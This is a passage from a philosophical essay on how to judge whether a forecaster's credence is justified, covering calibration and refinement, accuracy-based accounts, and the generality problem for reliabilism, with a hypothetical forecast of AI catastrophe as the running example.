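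Statisticians explain this by splitting the Brier score into two parts, as we did for the birdwatchers. One part is the calibration score *C*, which is 0 for both Nora and Paul. The other is the *refinement score*, the average of *r*(1 − *r*) over the groups, which is low when most of the claims in each group are true or most are false. In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting cases into bins and then labelling each bin with a number. Calibration depends on the labels, while the refinement score depends only on the sorting, and so reflects the forecaster's knowledge of the subject. Suppose it rains every other day. Someone who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones sorts the days perfectly but gives them the wrong labels, and gets a Brier score of 0.0625. Someone who says 50% every day uses the right label but can't tell which days will be rainy,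 and gets 0.25.

Wrong labels are also much easier to correct than poor sorting. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, we can read "70%" as 40% from then on. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the event's frequency on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number removes all the loss due to poor calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. Forecasters can achieve calibration without any knowledge of the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure that picks forecasts partly at random can guarantee calibration in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. Foster and Hart conclude that we should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

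Paul's refinement is at least as good as Nora's on every proper score, not only the Brier score, because his two groups are subdivisions of her single group, and subdividing never makes refinement worse. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that every proper score splits into calibration and refinement in the same way, and that forecasts calibrated by the Brier score are also calibrated by every other bounded proper score. But two perfectly calibrated forecasters can rank in one order on the Brier score and in another on a different proper score, because refinement depends on the score. If neither forecaster's groups subdivide the other's, there may be no answer to which of them is more informative until someone chooses a score.

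Dunn discusses a medical case with the same structure. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a broken finger. A doctor could give every patient a 70% probability of a break. Alternatively, the doctor could ask about pain, then give 90% to the 50 patients with severe pain, 45 of whom have a break, and 50% to the other 50, 25 of whom do. Both methods are perfectly calibrated if these frequencies are no accident, yet any doctor would prefer to ask about pain. Dunn replies that asking about pain makes the method more informative, not more reliable, and that reliability is only one virtue among several. This is reasonable as a claim about the word "reliable". But he also suggests that a doctor who could use either method would be better justified in asking about pain, because that method uses all the evidence the other uses and more. If so, justification requires something beyond calibration,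 and that requirement concerns evidence.

### Fitting the credence to the evidence

Tang makes evidence part of the theory. He considers a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city and forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning without looking at the latest weather data. She is calibrated, but if the data in front of her point strongly to rain, her 20% forecast is not justified.

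A *ground* is the evidence or experience on which someone actually bases a belief or credence. Tang adapts the philosopher William Alston's theory of belief and proposes that a credence of *x* is justified only if it has a ground and the objective probability of the claim, given that ground, is about *x*. By "objective probability" he means a hypothetical frequency: how often such claims would be true in similar cases where someone based the same credence on the same ground. When the ground consists of other credences, those must be justified too. Mara's 10% would therefore be justified only if her 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 were, much as Goldman's second clause requires.

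Tang uses hypothetical frequencies to handle events that happen only once. If a world contains one coin and someone tosses it once, the actual frequency of heads is 0 or 1, but we can imagine many tosses of similar coins. It is harder to imagine many repetitions of Charles Darwin's birth in 1809. Suppose a pupil is 90% confident that Darwin was born that year because her biology teacher told her. Tang would look at other claims about Darwin to which she gives 90% because the same teacher made them. If about 90% of those are true, her credence may well be justified. Mara's 10% forecast would likewise need to be judged alongside other claims to which she gives 10% on similar grounds.

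A credence can fit its ground and still be a poor response to what the person knows. Pettigrew (2021), in *What is justified credence?*, gives the example of an urn of 100 numbered balls, half white and half black. You draw a ball and see that it is white and numbered 73, but you ignore the colour and, going by the number alone, put 50% on ball 73 being white. Given only the number, the objective probability is 50%, so your credence fits its ground even though you can see that the ball is white.

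In a similar case from Tang, people are confident that an elephant is in front of them because they seem to see one, and they ignore their memory of having taken a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. He therefore adds a second condition, that the person must not have any more inclusive ground given which the objective probability would differ noticeably from *x*. Anyone who has seen both the number and the colour of ball 73 has such a ground, so a credence of 50% is unjustified. The forecaster who ignores her weather data fails this condition for the same reason.

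Pettigrew thinks Tang's condition treats similar people differently. Imagine a friend rolls a fair die and looks at the result. He tells you that the number is less than 4 and, separately, that it is greater than 1. He tells me that it is 2 or 3. We both put 50% on an even number, just because the die is fair. Our information is equivalent, and given all of it the probability of an even number is one half. But one of your grounds is that the number is less than 4, and given that ground alone the probability is one third. By Tang's condition, my credence is justified and yours is not, though we reasoned equally well.

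Pettigrew would ask separately whether a credence fits the ground on which the person bases it and whether it fits the most inclusive ground the person has. Your 50% for ball 73 fits the number, on which you based it, but not everything you saw. In the die case, both of our credences pass both tests. The distinction helps in grading Mara, because she may have reasoned well from the material she used but left out something she knew.

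### Why a match is worth having

Pettigrew argues that Dunn's theory, which is about processes, and Tang's, which is about evidence, agree about every case if we leave out the extra condition that caused trouble with the die and let the ground determine what the process is. He borrows a rule from the philosopher Juan Comesaña, by which the relevant process is forming this credence in this claim on this ground. Such a process produces only one credence, so it is calibrated if that credence equals the share of nearby cases where the person has the ground in which the claim is true. That share is roughly what Tang means by objective probability.

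But Pettigrew thinks that neither theory explains why we should want justified credences. A credence could match many quantities that don't matter to us, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who have formed any opinion on the matter, so we need a reason to care about matching a frequency. Calibration does not seem valuable in itself, since people can achieve it simply by giving 50% to every claim and its negation. Someone who gives 99% to a truth and 1% to its negation is not perfectly calibrated, but is much closer to the truth.

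Pettigrew's own answer starts from accuracy, meaning that we want a credence to be high if the claim is true and low if it is false. On his account, a credence is justified if no other credence in the same claim has a noticeably higher expected accuracy, where we calculate the expectation from the objective probability of the claim given the ground. If that probability is *p*, the birdwatching formula gives a credence of *x* an expected Brier score of (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *x* equals *p*. Other strictly proper scores are also best at that point. Pettigrew thus arrives at the same number as Dunn and Tang, but he gives a reason for wanting it, which is that on average it brings people with that ground closer to the truth than any other number would.

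This also shows what was wrong with comparing Bela and Carl. We should compare Bela's 70% with the other credences he could have based on a red patch, and none of those would do better. Carl could have done much better with a blue patch by saying 95%.

The same reasoning yields a threshold for ordinary beliefs, which Goldman left vague. Suppose a true belief has a value of *R*, a false one has a value of −*W*, and suspending judgment has a value of zero. Believing a claim with objective probability *p* then has an expected value of *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*, which is positive only if *p* is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). How reliable a process has to be therefore depends on how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is. If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 80%.

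I find Pettigrew's explanation convincing as far as it goes, but

 it leaves open how close to *p* a credence has to be. Suppose claims like Mara's, on grounds like hers, are true 4% of the time. Her 10% then has an expected Brier score of 0.042, against 0.0384 for the best credence. The difference is tiny, so her 10% might pass as nearly the best, although it is two and a half times too high and a government might act quite differently on the two numbers.

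A forecaster also has to find *p*. Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, points out that all three accounts refer to objective probabilities that people do not know when they form their credences. Clifton instead proposes choosing a set of models of how the data might arise and a measure of reliability, such as a method's average or worst error over those models, and then using the method that does best on that measure. A credence is then justified only relative to those choices, which can make a large difference. Suppose 100 independent cases with the same unknown chance of disaster have produced no disasters. If we minimize the average squared error, giving equal weight to every chance from 0 to 1, we estimate the chance at 1/102, or about 1%. If we minimize the worst expected squared error, we estimate it at 5/110, or about 4.5%.

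### Accuracy across similar worlds

Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, returns to average accuracy, but averages over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. On his account, the reliability of a credence in a claim is its average accuracy across the worlds relevantly similar to ours. He measures accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher numbers are better. His example has just two relevant worlds, and it is raining in one of them. The table includes the two credences he considers and adds a third, 0.5.

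| Credence in rain | Accuracy in the rainy world | Accuracy in the sunny world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A credence of 0.2 is more reliable than one of 0.9 even if it is raining, because average accuracy across the two worlds does not depend on which one is ours. The best credence is 0.5, the share of the worlds where it rains. Beddor proves that the most reliable credence in a claim is the share of worlds where the claim is true, for any finite set of worlds and any strictly proper score. An observer who knows only that the actual world is in the set, and gives every world in it the same credence, expects any credence to be as accurate as its average over the set. His own credence in a claim is the share of worlds where it is true. Since the score is strictly proper, he expects that credence to do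 best, so it must have the highest average. If an AI catastrophe happens by 2100 in a tenth of the relevant worlds, 10% is the most reliable credence, whether or not one happens in ours.

Beddor intends this measure for *priors*, the credences people have before they get any evidence. It gives the wrong result for later credences. Suppose it rains in half of the relevant worlds, and what people see through the window is right 90% of the time. Someone who looks out and sees rain should raise their credence in rain from 50% to 90%. Yet over the whole set of worlds, a credence of 90% has a lower average accuracy than one of 50%. Beddor therefore grades the way people revise their credences. Over the worlds where the person looks out, a rule of adopting 90% after seeing rain and 10% otherwise has an average accuracy of 0.91, while always staying at 50% has 0.75.

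The rule must give the same credence whenever the evidence is the same. Otherwise, the best rule would be to give rain a credence of 100% exactly when it is raining. Under this restriction, if the evidence is true and people can tell what evidence they have, the best rule is to take all the worlds where the person has that evidence and set the credence to the share of them where the claim is true. Tang and Pettigrew recommend the same number if we measure their frequencies over the same worlds. Mara already had a lot of evidence in 2026, so this part of the theory covers her forecast.

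Beddor also suggests that, to count as justified, a credence may have to reach the highest reliability score that the person can attain on the topic. This threshold would give the right verdict on the birdwatchers. On Beddor's scale, Bela meets his threshold with 0.79, the most that anyone can get from red patches. Carl scores 0.83 but falls short because he could have scored 0.9525. Similarly, forecasters who take on a very hard question would not fail merely because nobody can score well on it.

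However, Tang had already considered a standard based on the best process available to a person, and found it too easy to meet. Suppose a man knows that the platform would be empty if the train had left, and sees that the platform is full, but cannot put the two together. He has a low credence that the train is still there. His credence hardly seems perfectly justified, even if he can do no better. Beddor can reply that it is justified but less than ideal, which is what he says about people who cannot follow all the rules of probability. But the grade then depends on the person's abilities as well as the forecast. If Mara's temperament kept her from going below 10% when the best credence was 1%, she would pass, while a calmer forecaster who gave the same number on the same evidence would fail. Someone deciding how much to trust her 10% needs to know how far it is from the best credence, whether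 or not she could have come closer.

To find that distance, we would need to know which worlds are relevantly similar to ours. Beddor leaves open whether these are nearby worlds or worlds where conditions are normal for forming beliefs. A catastrophe might be common among worlds with an AI industry like the one in 2026 and rare among worlds where people have developed some powerful new technology, so choosing the worlds raises the generality problem again.

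## The generality problem: one forecast, many types

Before anyone can ask how a process performs across a range of worlds, they have to know which process they are asking about. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists have no good way of saying. In their main example, Smith, who is familiar with the common species of trees, looks out of a window one sunny afternoon and sees a maple close by. She forms the belief that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, so reliabilists need to show that a reliable process produced it. The argument that they cannot yet do so goes like this:

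1. Only types of process can be reliable or unreliable. The events in the light, in Smith's eyes and in her brain that led to her belief happened only once.
2. Those events belong to endlessly many types, because every property of the process defines one.
3. These types differ widely in reliability.
4. Therefore, reliabilism implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified until reliabilists say which type counts.

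The third premise is easy to check against some of the types that Conee and Feldman list.

| Type of process | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Forming a belief by sight | Fairly high |
| Judging that a maple is near from the look of a maple leaf | Very high |
| Judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction | Low |

Smith's process belongs to the last type because a window pane is a solid obstruction. Her judgment was good because glass, unlike most solid obstructions, is transparent. Beddor adds some types that common sense rules out, such as using one's eyes on a Tuesday afternoon, or forming a belief about a maple while wearing clean Converse shoes. Even without these, several sensible types remain.

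An example in *The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson 2012) suggests that more detailed types don't always give better verdicts. Weatherson imagines reading in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is the president, and believing it. In 2012, believing what newspapers print was a very reliable type of process, but believing what *The Onion* prints was highly unreliable. The still narrower type of believing what *The Onion* takes for granted about who holds office is probably reliable, since satirists usually get such things right. The verdict changes twice as we add detail, and we have no rule for where to stop.

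Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, grants the premises for the sake of argument, but questions whether they make reliabilism "radically incomplete", as Conee and Feldman claim. A definition of justification can be correct even if people cannot use it as a test. Feldman had already written in *Reliability and Justification* (1985) that he was not asking for a practical method of identifying types. But it is doubtful that reliabilists have a complete definition. Conee and Feldman compare them to someone who explains that horses win races by being of "the suitable type". If this person finds something suitable about each winner only after the race, they have claimed only that something makes each horse win. "The relevant type" is just as empty until someone explains it. People who grade forecasts do need a practical method, so they face the problem even if philosophers could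 accept leaving it unsolved.

### Three demands on a solution

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. One is that it must be principled, meaning that a general rule must pick out the type wherever there is a definite fact about justification. The rule can be vague or depend on context, but nobody may choose the type afresh for each belief. Otherwise, people could choose a type to fit a verdict they had already reached. Someone who admires Mara could grade her 10% forecast by her own track record, and someone who thinks her alarmist could grade it by the record of predictions of doom.

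The rule also has to give plausible verdicts. Grading each forecast by the same person's other forecasts from that calendar month would be easy and leave no room for favouritism, but Mara's results on other questions that month have little to do with whether her 10% forecast is any good.

Finally, the rule must not be a disguised appeal to good evidence. Conee and Feldman describe a theory with only two types of process, believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence. An evidentialist would probably like its verdicts, but the theory is reliabilist in name only. If we sorted forecasts into well-supported and poorly supported ones and then looked up each group's track record, we would first have to judge Mara's evidence, and that judgment would largely settle her grade.

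Any two of these conditions are easy to meet together, but meeting all three is difficult. Choosing types case by case can give plausible verdicts without mentioning evidence. The calendar rule is principled and doesn't mention evidence. The rule about adequate evidence is principled and gives plausible verdicts.

### The types of Mara's forecast

Suppose Mara has answered 50 questions about technology, such as whether a company would release a product by a certain date, in addition to her 200 geopolitical questions. Suppose also that researchers have scored several hundred estimates that other people made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The scores in this table are invented.

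| Type to which Mara's 10% belongs | Average Brier score (invented) | Compared with always saying 50% (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| All of Mara's forecasts | 0.15 | Much better |
| Mara's forecasts about technology | 0.24 | Barely better |
| Anyone's estimates that multiply several steps | 0.30 | Worse |
| Forecasts of events over fifty years ahead | No scores yet | No verdict |
| This forecast alone | 0.01 without a catastrophe, 0.81 with one | Much better or much worse |

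If the pass mark is 0.25, Mara passes easily when graded by her whole record, only just passes when graded by her record on technology, and fails when graded by the record of people who multiply steps. We can't grade her by forecasts more than fifty years ahead.

Brier scores partly reflect how hard the questions were, so a reliabilist who agrees with Dunn would compare calibration instead. This changes the figures but does not remove the disagreement. Suppose Mara gave a 10% chance to each of 40 geopolitical events, of which 4 happened, and to each of 10 technological ones, of which 3 happened. Suppose other people's multiplied estimates came to 10% for 100 events, of which 25 happened. If we replace her 10% with the observed frequency for its type, it becomes 14% when the type is all of her forecasts, 30% when it is her forecasts about technology, and 25% when it is multiplied estimates.

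Olsson points out that reliabilists do not need to find a single type, only a set of types that are either all reliable or all unreliable. This helps with Smith more than with Mara. If every sensible type for Smith's process is reliable enough, her belief is justified whichever one we choose. But Mara's forecast is a number, and people may act differently on 14% than on 30%, so the types would have to agree much more closely for the choice between them not to matter.

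### Types that are too broad or too narrow

Feldman's 1985 paper distinguishes two ways a choice of type can go wrong. The *no-distinction problem* arises when a type is so broad that it includes beliefs of obviously different quality. Conee and Feldman illustrate this with brief and hasty scanning, one of Goldman's own examples of a type. A glance into the back yard is enough to know that there is a tree, but not how many leaves it has. If brief and hasty scanning is the relevant type, the two beliefs are equally justified.

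Mara's average of 0.15 hides a similar difference. If her 50 technology forecasts average 0.24, her 200 geopolitical ones must average 0.1275, since (200 × 0.1275 + 50 × 0.24) / 250 = 0.15. Grading every forecast at 0.15 therefore overrates her technology forecasts and underrates her geopolitical ones. Dividing her record by subject would help, but forecasts on the same subject could still differ in quality, since she may have researched some technology questions for a week and answered others on a train. Conee and Feldman describe the same problem with eyesight. Even among beliefs about species formed from close, unobstructed views in bright sunlight, quality varies with whether the person knows the species, is drunk or expects a trick.

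If we keep adding details to a type, we eventually reach one with only one member, which leads to the *single-case problem*. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The belief is moderately justified if we classify the process as seeing, highly justified if we classify it as seeing in favourable conditions, and impeccably justified if we classify it as seeing in favourable conditions at this very place and time. The last type is perfectly reliable only because it produced one belief, which was true.

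The result is even stranger for credences. If Mara's forecast is the only member of its type, the frequency of catastrophe for that type is either 0 or 1. Her calibration score is then the same as her Brier score, 0.01 or 0.81, because the refinement score of a single case is always 0. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% could be perfectly calibrated. Someone who puts 10% on drawing a black ball from an urn with one black ball and nine white ones plainly has the right credence, but if that draw is the only member of its type, they are miscalibrated whichever colour they draw.

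More forecasters would not help if they were all forecasting the same event. Suppose a thousand people put 10% on an AI catastrophe by 2100. The type "forecasts of this event" has a thousand members, but they all share one outcome, so the frequency is still 0 or 1. Conee and Feldman discuss a similar problem with beliefs in necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic. A type that includes only beliefs in one such truth is perfectly reliable, however foolishly people formed those beliefs.

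Reliabilists can avoid these results by counting possible cases as well as actual ones. Tang describes a weather forecaster who makes one forecast and then dies. Following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, we could call him *potentially calibrated* if he would have been calibrated had he lived and kept making similar forecasts. It is easy to imagine those forecasts, which would be about the weather on later days. It is less clear what Mara's similar forecasts would be. They might be about other threats to humanity, other effects of AI, or next year's treaties, and she might be well calibrated about treaties but badly calibrated about threats. We have to choose between these types before we can say whether she is potentially calibrated, so the generality problem remains.

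Dunn's advice to vary only what is accidental helps somewhat. The laws of nature stay fixed, but it can vary whether everyone in a coffee shop is an only child. With Mara's forecast, it is often hard to tell which patterns are accidental. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. This may be an accident of who raised money at the right time, or it may be more or less inevitable because the systems cost so much. If it is an accident, the nearby cases include some with hundreds of such companies, and Mara's three numbers might fit those cases much better or much worse.

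### The range of situations

Even if everyone agreed that the relevant type was multiplying the probabilities of several steps, they would still need to decide in which situations to measure its reliability. Conee and Feldman regard this as a separate task for reliabilists. They provisionally accept Alston's proposal that a type is reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce would be true across many different situations like the ones we usually encounter. In a note, they point out that "we" could mean humanity or all sentient life, and that it is unclear whether perception during space travel would be atypical however common such travel became. People may also be especially perceptive in rare emergencies, and if emergencies are atypical, the justified beliefs people form in them might not come from reliable types. It is at least as hard to say which situations are typical for someone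 forecasting an AI catastrophe, since no one has ever encountered such a catastrophe.

On Beddor's account, the most reliable credence is the share of relevantly similar worlds where the claim is true. Suppose a world counts as similar only if it matches ours in everything that affects whether a catastrophe happens. If those factors settle the outcome, a catastrophe happens in all the similar worlds or in none, and the best credence is again 1 or 0. Too narrow a range of worlds can therefore cause the same problem as too narrow a type.

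Beddor mentions a version of his theory that has no sharp boundary between similar and dissimilar worlds. Every possible world counts, but closer or more normal worlds have more weight, and the weights add up to 1. The best credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Suppose only two groups of worlds have any weight, and worlds within each group count equally. A catastrophe happens in 30% of the worlds with an AI industry like ours, and in 1% of the worlds with some other powerful new technology. If the two groups have equal weight, the best credence in a catastrophe is 15.5%. It is 27.1% if the worlds like ours have nine tenths of the weight, and 3.9% if they have one tenth. This version replaces the choice of a boundary with a choice of weights, and the answer depends just as heavily on that choice.

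### The period

Reliability can also change over time. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of storm forecasting, which has become more accurate thanks to better observation technology. It may become less accurate again if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Frise asks which forecasts determine whether storm forecasting is reliable at a given time, and calls this the *temporality problem*.

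He considers five answers. To compare them, suppose forecasters make 1,000 storm forecasts in each of three periods. They get 400 right in the past, 900 in the present and 450 in the future. A process counts as reliable if more than half of its outputs are true. The table gives the verdict under each answer at the end of each period.

| What determines reliability | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
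| Forecasts made around that time | Unreliable (40%) | Reliable (90%) | Unreliable (45%) |
| All forecasts up to that time | Unreliable (40%) | Reliable (65%) | Reliable (58%) |
| Forecasts in one fixed period, here the present | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (90%) | Reliable (90%) |
| All forecasts that anyone will ever make | Reliable (58%) | Reliable (58%) | Reliable (58%) |
| Whether the record to date is always above half | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

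Frise argues that none of these answers is satisfactory. If reliability can change, as in the first two rows, a process with a record near the threshold may keep crossing it. He imagines Maria, who watches a sunset and continually forms the belief that the sun is still setting. Her belief could be justified at one moment and unjustified at the next because strangers elsewhere made mistakes, though nothing had changed for her. If reliability is fixed by a single period, as in the third row, it is hard to explain why that period should matter for everyone who ever lives. The instability in the first two rows is less worrying when we grade credences by a score instead of a threshold, because one more outcome in a long record changes the score only slightly.

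Frise argues that this problem is distinct from the generality problem, because we can settle either the type or the period without settling the other. Someone might still treat them as one problem by including the dates in the type, as in "storm forecasting between 2000 and 2034". But then the generality problem would be harder than people had thought, because the relevant types would have to be more specific than the ones reliabilists usually discuss.

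Mara's average of 0.15 might come from a score of 0.20 on her first 125 questions and 0.10 on her latest 125. Her recent score seems a fairer guide to a forecast she made in 2026, since she has probably learned from her mistakes. But the methods that worked for her in the 2020s may not suit a question about the decades up to 2100, just as today's storm forecasting may not suit a more erratic climate. Later forecasts might show whether this is so, but someone grading her now can't use them.

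### Where the process begins

The process that leads to a belief has no obvious starting point. Conee and Feldman note that perception could begin at the object someone sees, at the surface of the body, or at the start of conscious experience. Weatherson argues that this leads to a further generality problem, because a belief can be the end of several processes of different lengths. He uses the analogy of a journey from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. The traveller's last step completes the walk from the subway station, the trip from the airport and the whole journey. If the traveller is good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at getting to airports on time, the walk is a reliable process but the whole journey is not. It makes no sense to ask whether his arrival was reliable without saying where the process starts.

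Some cases of this kind are easy to resolve. Suppose someone believes an astrologer's prediction that Napoleon Bonaparte will win the US presidential election in 2013, and deduces that there will be a US presidential election that year. The last step is reliable if it is classed as deduction, but unreliable if it is classed as believing what follows from astrology. Weatherson replies that it belongs to a narrower type, deduction from an unreliably formed belief, which is unreliable. The inference also fails Goldman's requirement that its inputs be justified.

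This solution doesn't work when every step is reliable. Beddor describes a case, from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge but has never checked it. On Monday she sees that it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and infers that the gauge is right. She does the same every day that week, then concludes that the gauge is reliable. Reading a dial, trusting an accurate gauge and combining two beliefs all seem to be reliable processes. But together they amount to checking a gauge by trusting it, which would make a broken gauge look just as good. Weatherson discusses a case with the same structure and concludes that the final belief comes from both a reliable short process and an unreliable long one. Simple reliabilism then implies that the belief is both justified and unjustified. He considers this a substantial challenge to reliabilism, though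 not a refutation.

Beddor proposes that Roxanne should base her credence on all the evidence she has gained, which is only that the gauge gave certain readings. She may not raise it further by treating her beliefs about the tank as extra evidence, since she got those from the gauge. This fits his reliabilism, because he holds that the most reliable way to revise good initial credences takes all the evidence into account. This diagnosis of Roxanne's mistake is plausible, but it does not settle whose track record a grader should consult.

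For Mara, the choice of starting point makes a large difference. If the process begins with the multiplication, it is almost perfectly reliable. If it begins when she estimates the three numbers, its reliability depends on how good people are at making such estimates. If it begins when she divides the question into three steps, its reliability also depends on how often people who do this overlook other routes to the same result. The process might begin even earlier, if a friend had told her that the chance was about 10% and she adjusted her third number until the product agreed. Her notepad could look the same, but the calculation would only restate the friend's guess. A grader who starts further back will catch more of these mistakes, but will find fewer scored forecasts that were made the same way.

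## Proposed rules for choosing the type

Reliabilists have proposed several rules for choosing the relevant type. Some rules are based on the words people use for a process, and others on how the mind carries it out, the statistics of its results, or the evidence behind the belief. Another proposal keeps the type broad and narrows the range of situations considered. Conee and Feldman demand that any solution be principled and give plausible verdicts without relying on a hidden judgment of the evidence. Someone grading Mara's forecast also needs a rule that leads to a type with a track record.

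### What people would call it

Asked how Smith found out about the maple, most people would say that she saw it. Few would say that she perceived it, or that she classified a tree by species on a sunny afternoon. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, builds on this. He wants to answer Conee and Feldman, whom he reads as predicting that people will agree about which everyday beliefs are justified but not about which came from reliable processes, because normally nobody has named a type. In an example he quotes from them, Jones says he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it down a hill, jump-starting it, and praying. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, his listeners know which type he means. Conee and Feldman think ordinary talk about knowledge seldom supplies such a list.

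Olsson replies that people can agree on a category even if nobody has named one. He relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's studies in the 1970s of how people sort things. The same object can be a piece of furniture, a chair and a kitchen chair, but people usually call it a chair. In one of her studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between 530 and 533 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for a physical object. Rosch explained this as a compromise between using fewer, broader categories and using narrower ones that let us infer more about their members. If we know only that an object is furniture, we can infer almost nothing about it. If we know it is a chair, we can infer that it has a seat and a back and will hold a person, and learning that it is a kitchen chair adds little. People therefore settle on the broadest category from which they can infer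 a cluster of useful facts.

Olsson expects the same with beliefs. We learn little about how Smith formed her belief from hearing that she "perceived" a tree, but "saw" suggests that she was near it, that nothing opaque was in the way and that she is probably right. He therefore expects people to say that she saw the tree and, since they think of seeing as reliable, to agree that her belief came from a reliable process.

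He proposed testing this by showing two groups of people about twenty short films of someone forming a belief. One group would say whether each belief was justified, and the other whether the person had formed it reliably. If Conee and Feldman were right, the answers about reliability would be scattered. Martin Jönsson, a colleague of Olsson's, then ran similar experiments. He showed people clips in which characters reached conclusions, and asked how the characters had reached them. The viewers largely chose the same verbs, and for some clips they all agreed. The more reliable they thought a process was, the more justified they tended to think the belief. Jönsson also designed the experiment so that the order of the clips could not explain the results.

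These findings are good evidence that people can agree on a type without a prompt, but weaker evidence that they agree on the right one. Jönsson's definition, as Buijsman (2023) quotes it in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, makes a belief's justification depend on how reliable the person judging it *estimates* the process to be. If everyone overrated horoscopes, beliefs based on horoscopes would be justified relative to everyone. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, therefore treats these proposals as theories of what drives people's judgments about justification, which may have little to do with what makes a belief justified. Olsson calls his account descriptive and grants that it does not settle who is right when people classify a process differently.

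They might well do so with Mara. One person watching a film of her writing down three numbers and multiplying them could say that she calculated the answer, while another, noticing that she had no data for the numbers, could say that she guessed. Both are ordinary words, but most people think that calculating is reliable and guessing is not. Jönsson's clips showed everyday situations, so we can infer little about a case like this from his viewers' agreement. People might compromise on "predicting", but that type includes weather forecasts and horoscopes, and we can learn hardly anything about Mara from its record.

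Even "seeing" can be too broad a category. Goldman put to Olsson the case of John, who believes that he sees Susan although something partly blocks his view. Seeing is reliable, but seeing someone who is partly hidden is not. Yet John is reliable if only Susan's body is hidden and he can see her face clearly. Olsson amended his rule in response. We start with the narrowest category that anyone has put forward, judge whether it is reliable, and then choose the broadest category that includes the case and gets the same verdict. John's process therefore counts as seeing if he can see Susan's face, and as seeing someone who is partly hidden if he can't.

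Lyons objects that this rule doesn't limit how narrow a category can be. The narrowest contains only John's belief, so it is reliable if and only if that belief is true. Olsson expects that in practice people will soon stop suggesting narrower categories. That fairly describes most conversations, but it makes the type depend on when people run out of suggestions.

The amended rule has a further problem for forecasts because it preserves only the verdict. Suppose we use the invented scores from before, with a pass mark of 0.25, and consider only two categories: all of Mara's forecasts, which average 0.15, and her forecasts about technology, which average 0.24. The narrower category passes, so the rule selects the broader one, which also passes. Her score has improved from 0.24 to 0.15, although we have learned nothing new about her. This does not matter if we only want to know whether a belief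 passes, but readers of a forecast want to know how far they can trust the number.

### How the mind does it

There is a fact about how Smith recognised the maple, whatever people would call it. She may have responded to the shape of a leaf, or to the bark. In 1995 William Alston, whose theory of belief Tang later adapted, proposed that such facts determine the type. On his view, a belief-forming process carries out a *function* in the mathematical sense, with features of experience as inputs and beliefs as outputs. Many functions could link Smith's experience to her belief, but Alston held that only one of them is actually operating in her mind. The colour of her socks is not an input to that function, so "judging trees in green socks" is not a candidate for the type.

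Conee and Feldman reply that many functions are at work at once. One maps the exact leaf shape that Smith noticed to the belief that a maple is near. Another maps any of a range of similar shapes to the same belief. A broader one maps many different shapes to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms. Smith's disposition to respond to this leaf is part of her broader disposition to tell trees apart by their leaves, and both are active when she recognises the maple. Conee and Feldman compare this to boiling a pot of water at sea level, which can be described as boiling water at that pressure, boiling water, or boiling a liquid. All three descriptions are physically accurate, and none is more real than the others.

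Alston also suggested using the most specific function, which would at least give a single answer. Conee and Feldman test this with a case in which Smith and Jones both look at a leaf whose edge has a pattern of tiny notches found only on elms. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones has decided, for no reason, that the magic number for elms is nine. He divides the number of notches by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. If the type includes only cases that start from exactly this pattern and end in the belief that the tree is an elm, it is perfectly reliable for both of them. Adding Jones's arithmetic to the type does not help, because the pattern still occurs only on elms. Yet his belief is absurd, and process reliabilists are supposed to distinguish good ways of getting from a leaf to a belief from bad ones.

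Lyons can explain that difference. He starts from *algorithms*, which are step-by-step procedures for getting from inputs to outputs. We can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, adding one of the numbers to itself repeatedly, or working digit by digit as children learn to do at school. These algorithms all give the same products, but psychologists would regard them as different processes. Each algorithm also covers many inputs. Jones could use his procedure of counting, dividing by six and consulting a magic number on other leaves too, where it would presumably fail. In an example that Buijsman takes from Lyons, someone tries to multiply two numbers by adding them together. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but Lyons considers that answer as unjustified as the person's other answers.

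Algorithms alone define types too broadly, because a drunk person may reason by the same steps as a sober one. Lyons therefore adds *parameters*, which are psychological variables, such as lighting, attention and mood, that affect mental processing according to some law. Two processes are of the same type if and only if they use the same complete algorithm with the same parameter values.

This rule answers the objection about many functions only if there is a limit to how finely we can divide algorithms. Lyons says that recognising dogs and recognising cats use the same algorithm if no brain injury could destroy one ability and spare the other. Parameters must appear in psychological laws, so the day of the week is not a parameter. The truth of the resulting belief is not one either, because it has no influence on how the mind produces that belief. Graders therefore can't narrow the type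 just to get the verdict they prefer.

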